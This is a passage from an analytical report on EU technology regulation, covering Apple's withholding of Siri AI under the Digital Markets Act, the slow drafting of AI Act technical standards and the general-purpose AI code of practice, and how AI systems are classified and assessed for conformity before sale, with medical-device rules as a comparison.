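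Both sides agree that Apple had an idea for a safeguard and wanted to launch before it was ready. They disagree about how developed the idea was and what Apple wanted to know. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quotes a Financial Times report that Apple first proposed the agent in November 2025, had still not built it by July 2026 and wanted assurances before starting work on it. A Commission official told the newspaper that contacts had been limited, that Apple gave no details beyond the general concept, and that it had focused on getting permission to comply late.

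According to Gruber, Apple sent a team with engineers to Brussels during the winter to ask whether the agent would comply if Apple built it. He says the Commission in effect told Apple to build it first, and that officials would then consult Apple's competitors and decide. Gruber had attended an Apple briefing and gives Apple's version more weight because the company made its claims on the record. No published document shows which version is correct.

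*No Siri AI in EU* (2026), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, collects reactions from developers, who were also divided. Tsai pointed out that Apple had never clearly said the Commission rejected the agent itself rather than the plan to launch 18 months before finishing it. Another developer, Kyle Howells, doubted that the agent would give competitors a fair chance. If a user asked for directions to the swimming spot a friend recommended, a competing assistant would have to let Apple's software search the messages and work with whatever came back, even if the competitor's own model was better at this kind of search.

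Relations improved over the following months, although Siri AI stayed off EU iPhones. MacRumors (2026) relayed a report of "constructive" talks on 30 June between Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology. In October Apple added a sentence about working constructively with the EU to its product information, according to *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026). Apple also left the EU out of the launch of the HomeView, a new tablet with a speaker. In December Cook's successor, John Ternus, said that Apple wanted to make Siri AI available to everyone, but in a way that preserved privacy and security. The assistant was still available only on Macs in the EU, according to trend's *KI-Siri* (2026), which reported his remarks.

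### The argument that withholding is prudent

Gruber and Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, have argued that a careful firm in Apple's position would hold its product back because the fines are very large, the duties are vague, and nobody will tell the firm beforehand whether its design is acceptable.

Under the DMA, the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. For Apple, which had sales of about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, 10% would be almost $42 billion. Actual fines have been far smaller. In April 2025, the Commission issued its first fines under the DMA, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

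The size of the fine Apple expects greatly affects its decision. Siri AI comes free with the phone's software, so launching it earns Apple money only indirectly, through sales of devices and services. Suppose launching would add €300 million to Apple's profit from the EU. If Apple expects a fine of €5 billion for getting the design wrong, launching pays only if the chance of a fine is below 6% (300 ÷ 5,000). If it expects another fine of €500 million, launching pays as long as the chance is below 60%. The first premise is therefore strongest for a firm that takes the legal maximum seriously. Apple may do so because it has already been in breach once.

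Whether the law is vague is harder to assess, because Apple's proposal raised two legal questions. The first was whether Apple could offer Siri AI for 18 months while competitors went without equivalent access. Article 6(7) is fairly clear on this, so Regnier's comparison with a speed limit fits. The second was whether the agent, once finished, would give competitors enough access. The law lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, and reasonable engineers could disagree about what is necessary when an AI assistant can read a person's messages. Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, objected to the speed-limit comparison for this reason, since a speed limit is a number and gatekeepers complain that the Commission keeps "moving goalposts".

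The complaint about subjective enforcement has some support outside technology companies. *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, criticises the Commission's compromise with Meta over personalised advertising. Its author doubts that Meta's subscription model fits the letter and spirit of the DMA, given the reasons the Commission gave for fining the company. If negotiation can change what counts as compliance, other gatekeepers can learn less from published decisions.

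On the third premise, Gruber's account of the winter meetings describes a real gap, even if the Commission is right that the proposal was thin. Apple did not want to spend up to two years on a system for the EU alone without knowing whether the Commission would accept it. The Commission had good reason not to promise approval of something that did not exist. It wanted the views of competing developers, who could not test an unbuilt agent. A conditional answer, such as a list of the functions the agent would have to offer, might have helped both sides. The DMA lets the Commission issue something similar, called a specification decision, which sets out in detail how a particular gatekeeper must meet a duty.

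Google's experience shows that launching was also a sensible choice. Google released Gemini on Android phones in the EU without waiting for an answer from regulators. Gruber, in a passage reproduced on Michael Tsai's blog (2026), described this as asking forgiveness, whereas Apple had asked permission. The Commission opened specification proceedings in January 2026 and in July ordered Google to give other AI services access to Android features that Gemini uses. Such a decision carries no fine, and Google kept Gemini on the market throughout.

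The July decision also gave Google more control than the Commission had first proposed. According to *Keeping the Gate* (2026), on Wolters Kluwer's blog, the decision covers twelve of the thirteen features in the April draft, but for five of them Google can require other firms to get certified under its own scheme. Apple might be able to use a similar scheme for its most sensitive functions. But Google learned these terms only after launch, and if it had guessed wrong, it might have had to redesign a product that millions of people were already using.

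### Bargaining, reluctance and ordinary delays

A firm may also withhold a product to put pressure on lawmakers. Apple (2025) asked the Commission in September 2025 to repeal the DMA, and later directly blamed that law in its announcement about Siri AI. Consumers then sent officials hundreds of emails accusing Brussels of depriving Europeans of new technology. Business Standard (2026) reported that the Commission had already ruled out repealing or changing the law in response to Apple's complaints, so if Apple was pursuing this strategy, it had not worked by then. Lobbying does not prove that the legal worry was insincere, since a firm that finds a law unworkable would also campaign against it.

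Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, told the French site Numerama in June that no engineers were working on a solution for the EU. Michael Tsai took this as a sign that Apple was hoping for a political way out. But we can't tell from the statement whether he is right, because Gruber's argument would also explain it, since a firm that cannot get an assurance has little reason to build.

There is better evidence that Apple does not want to give competitors this much access. Gruber himself wrote in August that he could not see Apple ever accepting what the Commission was demanding of Google on Android. If Apple objects to the access itself rather than to uncertainty about the rules, a clear answer in advance would only have confirmed that Siri AI was not coming to EU iPhones and iPads. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* addresses Apple's concern for privacy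 by pointing out that Apple was willing to launch Siri AI on the Mac, a much more open system where other firms' AI assistants can already run with many of the same risks.

Apple's handling of other requests also suggests that it is reluctant to comply. The Free Software Foundation Europe, a digital-rights group, reported in March 2026 that developers had made 56 formal requests for access to Apple's systems under the DMA, and that none had led Apple to develop a new solution. Apple had publicly disclosed closing 16 requests, ten of which it had refused on technical grounds. Some of these refusals may have been justified, and the count does not show how useful the requests were, but a company eager to comply would probably have accepted a few.

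Some delays have little to do with the EU. Apple released Siri AI in English on 14 September, and Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported that five more languages, not including German, would follow in October. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) speculates that the product was unfinished, that Apple used the EU as a scapegoat, and that a final version will reach the EU in spring 2027. China did not get Siri AI with the autumn release either, because Apple was still dealing with separate rules there.

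A German customer with both a Mac and an iPhone can use Siri AI in English on the Mac but not on the phone. Language and unfinished software cannot explain that difference, but the DMA can, because it covers iPhones and not Macs. The same split appeared with Apple Intelligence in 2024. This is good evidence that the law caused the delay on phones, but it does not show whether Apple feared a fine or did not want to share the features, since either motive would affect only the devices the DMA covers.

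*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) analyses Article 6(7) of the DMA from an economist's perspective. Scott Morton expects that Apple will not want to withhold products for long from a market she puts at 500 million people. She also argues that access to phone systems would raise the expected return from founding an AI company in Europe. If she is right, a count of missing products understates the DMA's benefits, because some would come from products that other firms have not yet built.

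### Measuring delayed and missing products

Most of the evidence consists of single episodes chosen because they made the news. The best-known attempt to count lost products concerns the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, they estimated that the law reduced total app use, and the benefit users got from apps, by about a third in the long run.

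These effects are large, but the study's design has limits. The GDPR applied to the whole EU at once and also affected foreign developers with EU users, so there was no similar group of apps entirely outside its reach to use as a comparison. Many of the apps that left had few users. The estimate of users' losses also leaves out whatever they gained from better privacy, which was the purpose of the law. Finally, the study measures the total effect of the GDPR, including the cost of complying with its clear requirements, so it cannot show how many apps would have stayed if developers could have gotten a binding answer about their duties.

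There is even less evidence on the DMA. Markeviciute examined the Commission's 83-page working document for its three-year review and found no quantified comparison of costs and benefits. The document reports gains for some smaller firms, such as a 250% rise in new users at the browser Aloha and a doubling of Firefox's daily users on iPhones in Germany and France. Civil-society organisations asked for public records of what the DMA had changed. Such records could help settle part of the dispute if they included the date each product became available inside and outside the EU, and the reason for any gap.

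### What the cases can say about the AI Act

Bard reached the EU before the AI Act became law, and Meta's pause began before the Act entered into force. Siri AI appeared after some of the Act's rules had begun to apply, but Apple's complaint was about the DMA. A favourable answer under the AI Act would not have released any of these products. A firm that wants certainty before launch may need it under several laws, from authorities that do not give assurances on each other's behalf.

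The AI Act does share the features that Gruber and Thompson rely on, namely fines linked to worldwide turnover and many terms left open to interpretation. A provider asking whether its system has an "appropriate level of accuracy" is in much the same position as Apple asking whether its agent would be enough. As with the company deciding how much to spend on testing, this uncertainty can lead a firm to do too much, do too little or stay out of the EU market.

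But the AI Act does not make a firm open its product to competitors. Apple had a commercial reason to resist Article 6(7) even if it fully understood the duty, while a company selling medical or recruitment software has no comparable reason to resist testing its system for errors. Delays under the AI Act should therefore result less from reluctance to comply and more from uncertainty and the cost of compliance. Advance answers would then be more useful under the AI Act than they would have been for Siri AI.

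The firms also differ in their access to regulators. Apple could send engineers to Brussels, and its chief executive could speak to a commissioner, but a start-up with ten employees can do neither. If the start-up drops a feature because its lawyer is unsure, it issues no press release and journalists don't report the decision. Most of the high-risk duties that could cause such decisions will not apply until December 2027 or later. To detect their effect, researchers would have to start recording now which AI products firms offer outside the EU and when, if ever, they bring them to European customers.

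## Technical standards and codes of practice

A start-up can follow a technical standard even if it cannot send engineers to Brussels. Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated general requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For example, EU law bans toys for small children if they have loose parts that could choke a child, and the matching standard treats a part as too small if it fits inside a specified test cylinder. The AI Act works the same way for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission points firms to a code of practice, which took less time to write than a standard but gives firms weaker protection.

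### From a request to the Official Journal

The European Commission starts the process by asking a European standards body for a standard. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects in the request: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts from industry, universities and civil society can join it through their national bodies.

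The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't draft or vote. Once a draft is ready, the public can comment on it and the national bodies vote. The Commission then compares the adopted text with the Act and with its own request. The standard gains legal effect only if the Commission is satisfied and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

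Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show that the system falls short, whereas a firm that does not follow the standard has to prove compliance itself. Article 82 also lets the authority act against a system that complies with the Act but endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard even after its citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

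The 2026 amendment, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, should simplify the system for firms covered by several laws. The Commission must now request standards that help firms comply with the AI Act and the older product laws together, so a maker of medical devices might not need two sets of tests. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, automatically satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

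### What a standard could add to "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy and makes the provider declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use, but it does not prescribe a metric. Suppose the recruitment-software firm adds its ranking feature and then tests how well the software spots missing certificates in 1,000 old applications, 200 of which lack one. The software flags 180 of those 200 and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 complete applications.

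| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applications classified correctly | (180 + 760) ÷ 1,000 | 94% |
| Missing certificates found | 180 ÷ 200 | 90% |
| Complete applications wrongly flagged | 40 ÷ 800 | 5% |
| Flags that are wrong | 40 ÷ 220 | 18% |

A vendor would probably advertise the first figure, but software that never flagged anything would score 80% on it. The averages can also hide differences between groups. If 100 of the complete applications contain foreign certificates and the software wrongly flags 20 of them, the error rate is 20% for these applicants and about 3% for everyone else.

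A standard could specify the metric, require separate results for groups likely to suffer more errors, and set a minimum number of test cases for each group. If a system makes errors on 20 of 100 foreign applications, its true error rate for that group probably lies between about 12% and 28%. With 80 errors in 400 applications, the range narrows to roughly 16% to 24%. Two laboratories that followed such a standard would get similar results, and the firm could run the test long before launch.

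Whether a 20% error rate is "appropriate" is harder to standardise. The Commission assesses drafts against a checklist that requires tests to be reproducible and the text to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Under the same checklist, drafters should avoid interpreting legal requirements. A standard that capped wrong flags at 5% would give the firm a definite answer, but would arguably interpret the word "appropriate". If the standard instead lets each provider set and justify its own limit, the firm knows how to measure its errors but not how many an authority will accept.

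### One cited standard since 2023

The Commission requested standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. It revised the request in June 2025. European Parliament Research gives the new deadline as August 2025 and reports that the two bodies missed that as well. Slides in a Council of the European Union paper give the new deadline as August 2026, but by then CEN and CENELEC had published a standard on only one of the ten subjects.

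That standard, EN 18286, deals with quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the citation followed on 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. This created the first presumption of conformity under the Act. It concerns Article 17, which governs how a provider organises its work, including its procedures for testing, handling data and monitoring products after sale. The recruitment-software firm can follow EN 18286 to show that it has a sound procedure for testing accuracy, but it still doesn't know what result the test has to produce.

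The Council's slides describe the standards as technically complex and the first of their kind. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission and its research centre reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, because the Commission had found it unsuitable, with a different aim and a different idea of risk. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to save time by letting some drafts skip the final vote if an earlier vote was favourable.

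In Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the national body that runs JTC 21's secretariat set out the position on 10 July 2026:

| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved, awaiting publication |
| Risk management, cybersecurity, logging, terminology | Public consultation |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, comments under review |
| Data quality, bias | With the Commission; public consultation expected in September |

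The Commission cited the quality standard a year after its October 2025 consultation draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). If the data-quality standard also takes a year from draft to citation, the Commission will cite it around September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment software begin. By then, a firm planning a December launch will already have collected its training data. The Danish list does not mention a general standard on accuracy.

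### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write technical rules itself, called common specifications. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Article 41* page and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law list two conditions. First, the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that depart from the request or neglect fundamental rights. Second, there must be no cited standard for the requirement and no prospect of one "within a reasonable period". The Commission must also consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the text.

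The missed deadlines satisfy the first condition. The second is more doubtful for most subjects, because drafts exist and some are well advanced. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gap and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This restraint keeps JTC 21's engineers involved, but it also means that standards bodies risk little by missing a deadline, and it leaves firms without an answer.

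### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and European Parliament Research noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested standards for them. Legislators had foreseen the gap and provided for codes of practice. The AI Office organised the drafting of the first code, and independent experts led four working groups. Nearly a thousand participants could comment, including model providers, academics and civil-society groups. The chairs published a third draft in March 2025, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until the end of that month to respond. The final text followed in July, about two months after the legal deadline.

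The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) described heated discussions around the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

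A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117* page shows, and the Commission must take the signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not create a presumption of conformity, so the Act does not oblige the AI Office to assume that a signatory has done enough. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show by other adequate means that it complies.

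Signatories to the safety chapter must first write a general framework that explains how they assess and limit serious risks, and share it with the AI Office. For each new model, they then write a model report that describes the model and its behaviour, the results of the safety tests, the measures taken against each risk and any reports by outside evaluators. They must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions their reasons would no longer hold.

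The company must notify the AI Office by sending it this report by the time the model goes on the market, but does not have to wait for a reply. If it acts in good faith, it can send a shorter interim report at launch and the full version up to 15 working days later. The Office can ask questions, test the model and, since August 2026, impose fines, but the company gains no protection if the Office does not respond. Filing a model report therefore does not secure the Office's agreement to a particular safety threshold.

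In October 2026 the Commission also explained some of the code's terms in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of the commitment on who within a company manages serious risks. It explains that a provider must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also includes a checklist for allocating them.

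### The end of "general validity"

Under the 2024 law the Commission could have given a code a stronger status. The Future of Life Institute's copies of the original and amended Article 56(6) show what changed:

| | Original text | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a code | By the AI Office and the AI Board, jointly | By the Commission, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion |
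| Publication of the assessment | By the AI Office and the Board | By the Commission |
| Approval | Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" | No such power |

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the first two changes mainly reduce the role of the Board, which represents the member states. The third removes the formal route by which a voluntary code could have gained legal force across the EU. The original article did not define general validity, so it was unclear whether an approved code would have bound companies that had not signed it. But approval would have required a vote by the member states, and a signatory could have cited that decision in its defence.

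The amendment removed the procedure for approving codes of practice but did not change Article 53(4). That provision still refers to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, as a summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* shows. It is now unclear whether the Commission's endorsement of the 2025 code counts as approval. The Commission can still impose binding common rules under *Article 56*(9) if it finds a code inadequate, but it can no longer give an adequate code general validity.

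### Who writes the standards, and what they should decide

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. The Commission answered with a survey of JTC 21, in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey is limited evidence against the complaint, because an independent consultant may have technology companies as clients and the Commission has no record of who employs the experts. A headcount also measures influence poorly, because a large company can pay its staff to attend every meeting.

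Other interests are also represented on the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management. The EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, for standards work in all fields, including AI.

The Commission argues that standards need engineers who know the products, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. These are good reasons to let companies take part, but they don't justify keeping that participation confidential. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but encouraged the Commission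 to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

Some technical choices also affect people's rights, a difficulty that wider membership would not remove. Suppose the recruitment-software firm makes its product more lenient towards foreign certificates. Wrong flags fall from 20% to 5% for applicants who hold them, but the software also fails to flag more applicants whose certificates really are missing. Engineers can measure both effects, but they have no special authority to decide how much extra checking employers should accept so that foreign applicants get a fairer chance.

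The Commission replies that it reviews the standards itself and that Parliament and the member states have the right to object. The EU's Court of Justice provides another check. It held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. But drafts and minutes remain closed to the public except during the consultation, and by then most of the choices are already in the text. It would be safer for standards to specify how to measure errors and for the Commission or the legislators to set any limit that determines who bears them. Common specifications could contain such limits, but the Commission has no plans to write any.

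Standards may also describe technology that developers have moved on from. JTC 21 began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and will still be working on most of its standards in 2027. Standards are voluntary, so a firm with a better method may use it, but it then loses the presumption of conformity. Standards on how to organise work, like EN 18286, go out of date more slowly than tests for a particular kind of model, but they give a firm less certainty about its product. The code of practice took about ten months to draft, while 41 months passed between the Commission's first request and the first citation of a standard. If standards for general-purpose models also took 41 months, a request made in December 2026 would lead to a first presumption of conformity in May 2030.

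## Assessment before sale

A provider must assess its own system before launch, whether or not a harmonised standard exists. It first decides whether the system is high-risk. If so, it carries out a conformity assessment, in some cases with a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

### Classification by the provider

Article 6(3) exempts a system that has a use listed in Annex III but poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, and a system has to meet only one:

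- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A provider can use the exemption without anyone's permission, but it must write down its reasoning before launch, register the system in an EU database and give national authorities the document on request. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers set to see how to escape AI Act's tighter regime*, reported controversy over a proposal to drop the registration. Legislators kept it in the July amendment but shortened the form. Providers still state which condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system.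 A job applicant who looks up a recruitment tool can therefore learn that its maker has claimed the exemption, but not the maker's reasons for claiming it.

The recruitment-software firm can probably use the exemption for its existing product but not for the ranking feature, because systems that profile people are excluded. It is unclear whether the exemption covers putting complete applications first. The firm can argue that the software checks the file rather than the person, but it must also show that the order doesn't materially influence who gets the job.

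The firm could test this before launch. Suppose recruiters invite 8% of applicants with a missing certificate to an interview when the files are in random order, and 2% when the software puts complete files first. If the software flags the missing certificate in both cases, only the order can explain the difference, and the firm should treat the feature as high-risk. If the two rates are about the same, the firm has good evidence for its file. A disclaimer would not be enough. Barnes & Thornburg's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* (2026) explains that a provider can't escape the high-risk category merely by asserting that it excludes high-risk uses.

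A market surveillance authority can still overturn the firm's conclusion, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 80* sets out the procedure. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt a classification evaluates the system against the exemption and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline. It also informs the Commission and the other member states if people use the system outside the authority's own country. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

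A firm that made an honest mistake should therefore get a chance to correct it before any fine under this procedure, and its written assessment is its best evidence of good faith. How much the chance to correct helps depends on the deadline. A firm that has never checked its training data or set up a risk management process might need a year to do so. If the authority allows three months, the firm will probably have to switch the feature off. Self-classification gives a firm an early answer about its exact product, but it does not bind any authority.

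### Classification of AI in regulated products

AI in products such as lifts and medical devices can be high-risk only if product law requires an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip that assessment if it follows harmonised standards, and lawyers disagree about whether AI in those products is high-risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Product makers to see AI Act interplay with EU safety rules* that the Commission had suggested in a guidance document that such AI could be high-risk, but dropped the document after a backlash.

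Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that these systems are high-risk, because otherwise the Act's rule on how to assess them would be pointless. The 2026 amendment supports this reading, since it lets manufacturers of high-risk products keep using a standards-based procedure without a notified body where product law allows it.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, also found a gap in the law. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in the higher risk classes, so AI used as a safety component in them is not covered by the high-risk rules, and the Act has no fallback provision for such cases.

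### Who carries out the conformity assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the assessment procedures for the uses listed in Annex III and refers makers of regulated products to the laws that cover those products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest validity of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit, education and other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | The provider | No certificate |
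| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years, if a notified body is used |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | Four years |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever product law requires, often a notified body | Five years |

When the provider does the assessment itself, the procedure is called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that its development process and plans for monitoring the product match the documentation. In its guide to the procedure, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends tests and trials as well as document checks, and considers the assessment passed once the provider has done all three. The provider then signs a declaration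 of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product.

The ranking feature would follow this route, so the firm that wrote the software would decide for itself whether a tool that wrongly flags 20% of foreign certificates has an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Internal control requires the firm to look for such errors and record its reasons, but nobody outside the firm has to agree with those reasons before the first sale.

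Biometric systems include those that identify people remotely, sort them by physical traits or recognise their emotions. Providers of these systems can use internal control only if they apply standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. By December 2026 the Commission had cited only the standard on quality management. Unless it cites others in time, these systems will need assessment by a notified body when the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

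A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for further tests and, if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, run its own. As a last resort, it can access the trained model and its parameters. If it refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

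The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, so the same authority examines the system before its first use and later enforces the law.

For regulated products, the 2026 amendment closed a gap that Jacobs and colleagues had criticised. Under the 2024 text, some procedures covered the product but not the organisation behind it. This omission matters for AI because a system's performance can deteriorate after the sale. The Commission's proposal would have created the opposite problem by allowing some assessments of the organisation without any test of the AI system. The final text requires an assessment of the quality management system and keeps the rules on examining documentation and testing.

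The amendment lets notified bodies that already work under product laws assess AI as well, and requires them to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's recitals, their temporary power to assess AI lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the AI rules for products start to apply. Manufacturers will therefore depend on how fast national authorities process the applications.

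### What a certificate proves and when it lapses

A certificate records a notified body's conclusion that a particular system met the Act's high-risk requirements when the body examined it. It identifies the provider and the system and lists any conditions. The provider can ask for an extension when the certificate expires. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct the problem. The provider can appeal.

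A provider can also lose a certificate because the notified body that issued it was at fault. Under the rules reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, if a notified body loses its designation, the national authority must review the effect on the certificates that body issued. The authority must also make the body suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

Any substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A new intended purpose also counts as a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after the sale, changes in performance are not substantial if the provider specified them in advance and covered them in the original assessment.

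Suppose the recruitment-software firm lets its ranking model keep learning from employers' feedback. In its first assessment, the firm describes how the model will adapt and sets a limit of 5% on wrong flags for any group of applicants. Changes that fit that description and stay within the limit need no new assessment. If the firm replaces the underlying language model with another company's, it will probably have to start again, because the old test results are little evidence of how the new model behaves. Under internal control, the firm makes this judgement itself, and an authority may later disagree. With a certified system, the provider must report the planned change to the notified body, which decides whether to require a full assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate. The provider then gets an outside decision before each major update, but has to wait for it.

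Neither a certificate nor a declaration prevents later enforcement. EU law requires market surveillance authorities to take due account of certificates, but not to accept their conclusions. The notified body may have seen incomplete documents, or the system may behave differently with real users. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the CE marking does not protect a provider from claims for damage caused by a defective product. A certificate helps a provider show that it took care, and an authority may reduce a fine for that reason, but the Act does not guarantee a reduction.

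### The AI Office's assessments under Article 75(1e)

The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office a role before sale as well as after it. Under the new Article 75(1e), the Office is responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems within its exclusive remit. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task from a body that performs it badly.

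Few systems will qualify, because the Office's remit largely excludes AI in regulated products and, as the law stands, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need an outside assessment. The provision would apply, for example, to a company that builds a customer-service assistant on its own language model and wants it to detect anger in callers' voices. A competitor that licenses the same model would instead go to a notified body of its choice.

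This is close to pre-clearance in form. The assessment must verify that the system complies and "may be placed on the market", and the Commission is responsible for both the assessment and later enforcement. But the article does not protect the provider from later penalties. It has no equivalent of the declaration the Office can make to close an investigation after accepting commitments.

A company fined for a system approved on the Commission's behalf could argue in court that it was entitled to rely on the approval. This argument would be reasonable if the facts had not changed, but the company cannot know before launch whether the court would accept it. Most firms that want an answer also cannot use the procedure. For example, the AI Office supervises a developer that builds a recruitment tool on its own model, but the developer must use internal control and cannot ask for an assessment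 under this article.

Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Medical devices are a good case for studying what might follow, because the EU has already made outside assessment stricter for thousands of products.

### Why the EU tightened the rules on medical devices

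Under the EU's earlier directives, notified bodies already had to approve most higher-risk medical devices. In 2010 French authorities found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. The notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system, but the company hid the silicone from TÜV Rheinland's auditors. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make unannounced inspections or test devices, but had to act on signs of a problem.

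Statistical evidence also suggested that quicker approval in the EU carried risks for patients. In a 2016 BMJ study, Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. Safety alerts or recalls affected 27% of those first approved in the EU and 14% of those first approved in the United States, where the regulator usually demanded more clinical evidence. After adjustment for other factors, the rate for devices approved first in the EU was nearly three times as high. The study was observational, so differences between the devices may explain part of the gap.

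The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) followed in 2017. It requires stronger clinical evidence, moves many products into higher risk classes and sets stricter requirements for notified bodies. These bodies must audit manufacturers every year and make unannounced visits. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies includes periodic audits but does not expressly require unannounced ones, so it may be weaker against a provider that tests one system and sells another.

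### Queues, postponed deadlines and withdrawn products

The MDR took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. All notified bodies had to qualify again under the stricter rules, and manufacturers needed new certificates for products that had been on sale for years. The European Commission (2026) counted 53 notified bodies designated under the MDR or the related regulation on diagnostic tests, up from 51 in March 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

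Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) gives running totals for the members of the notified bodies' association, which issue about four-fifths of all certificates:

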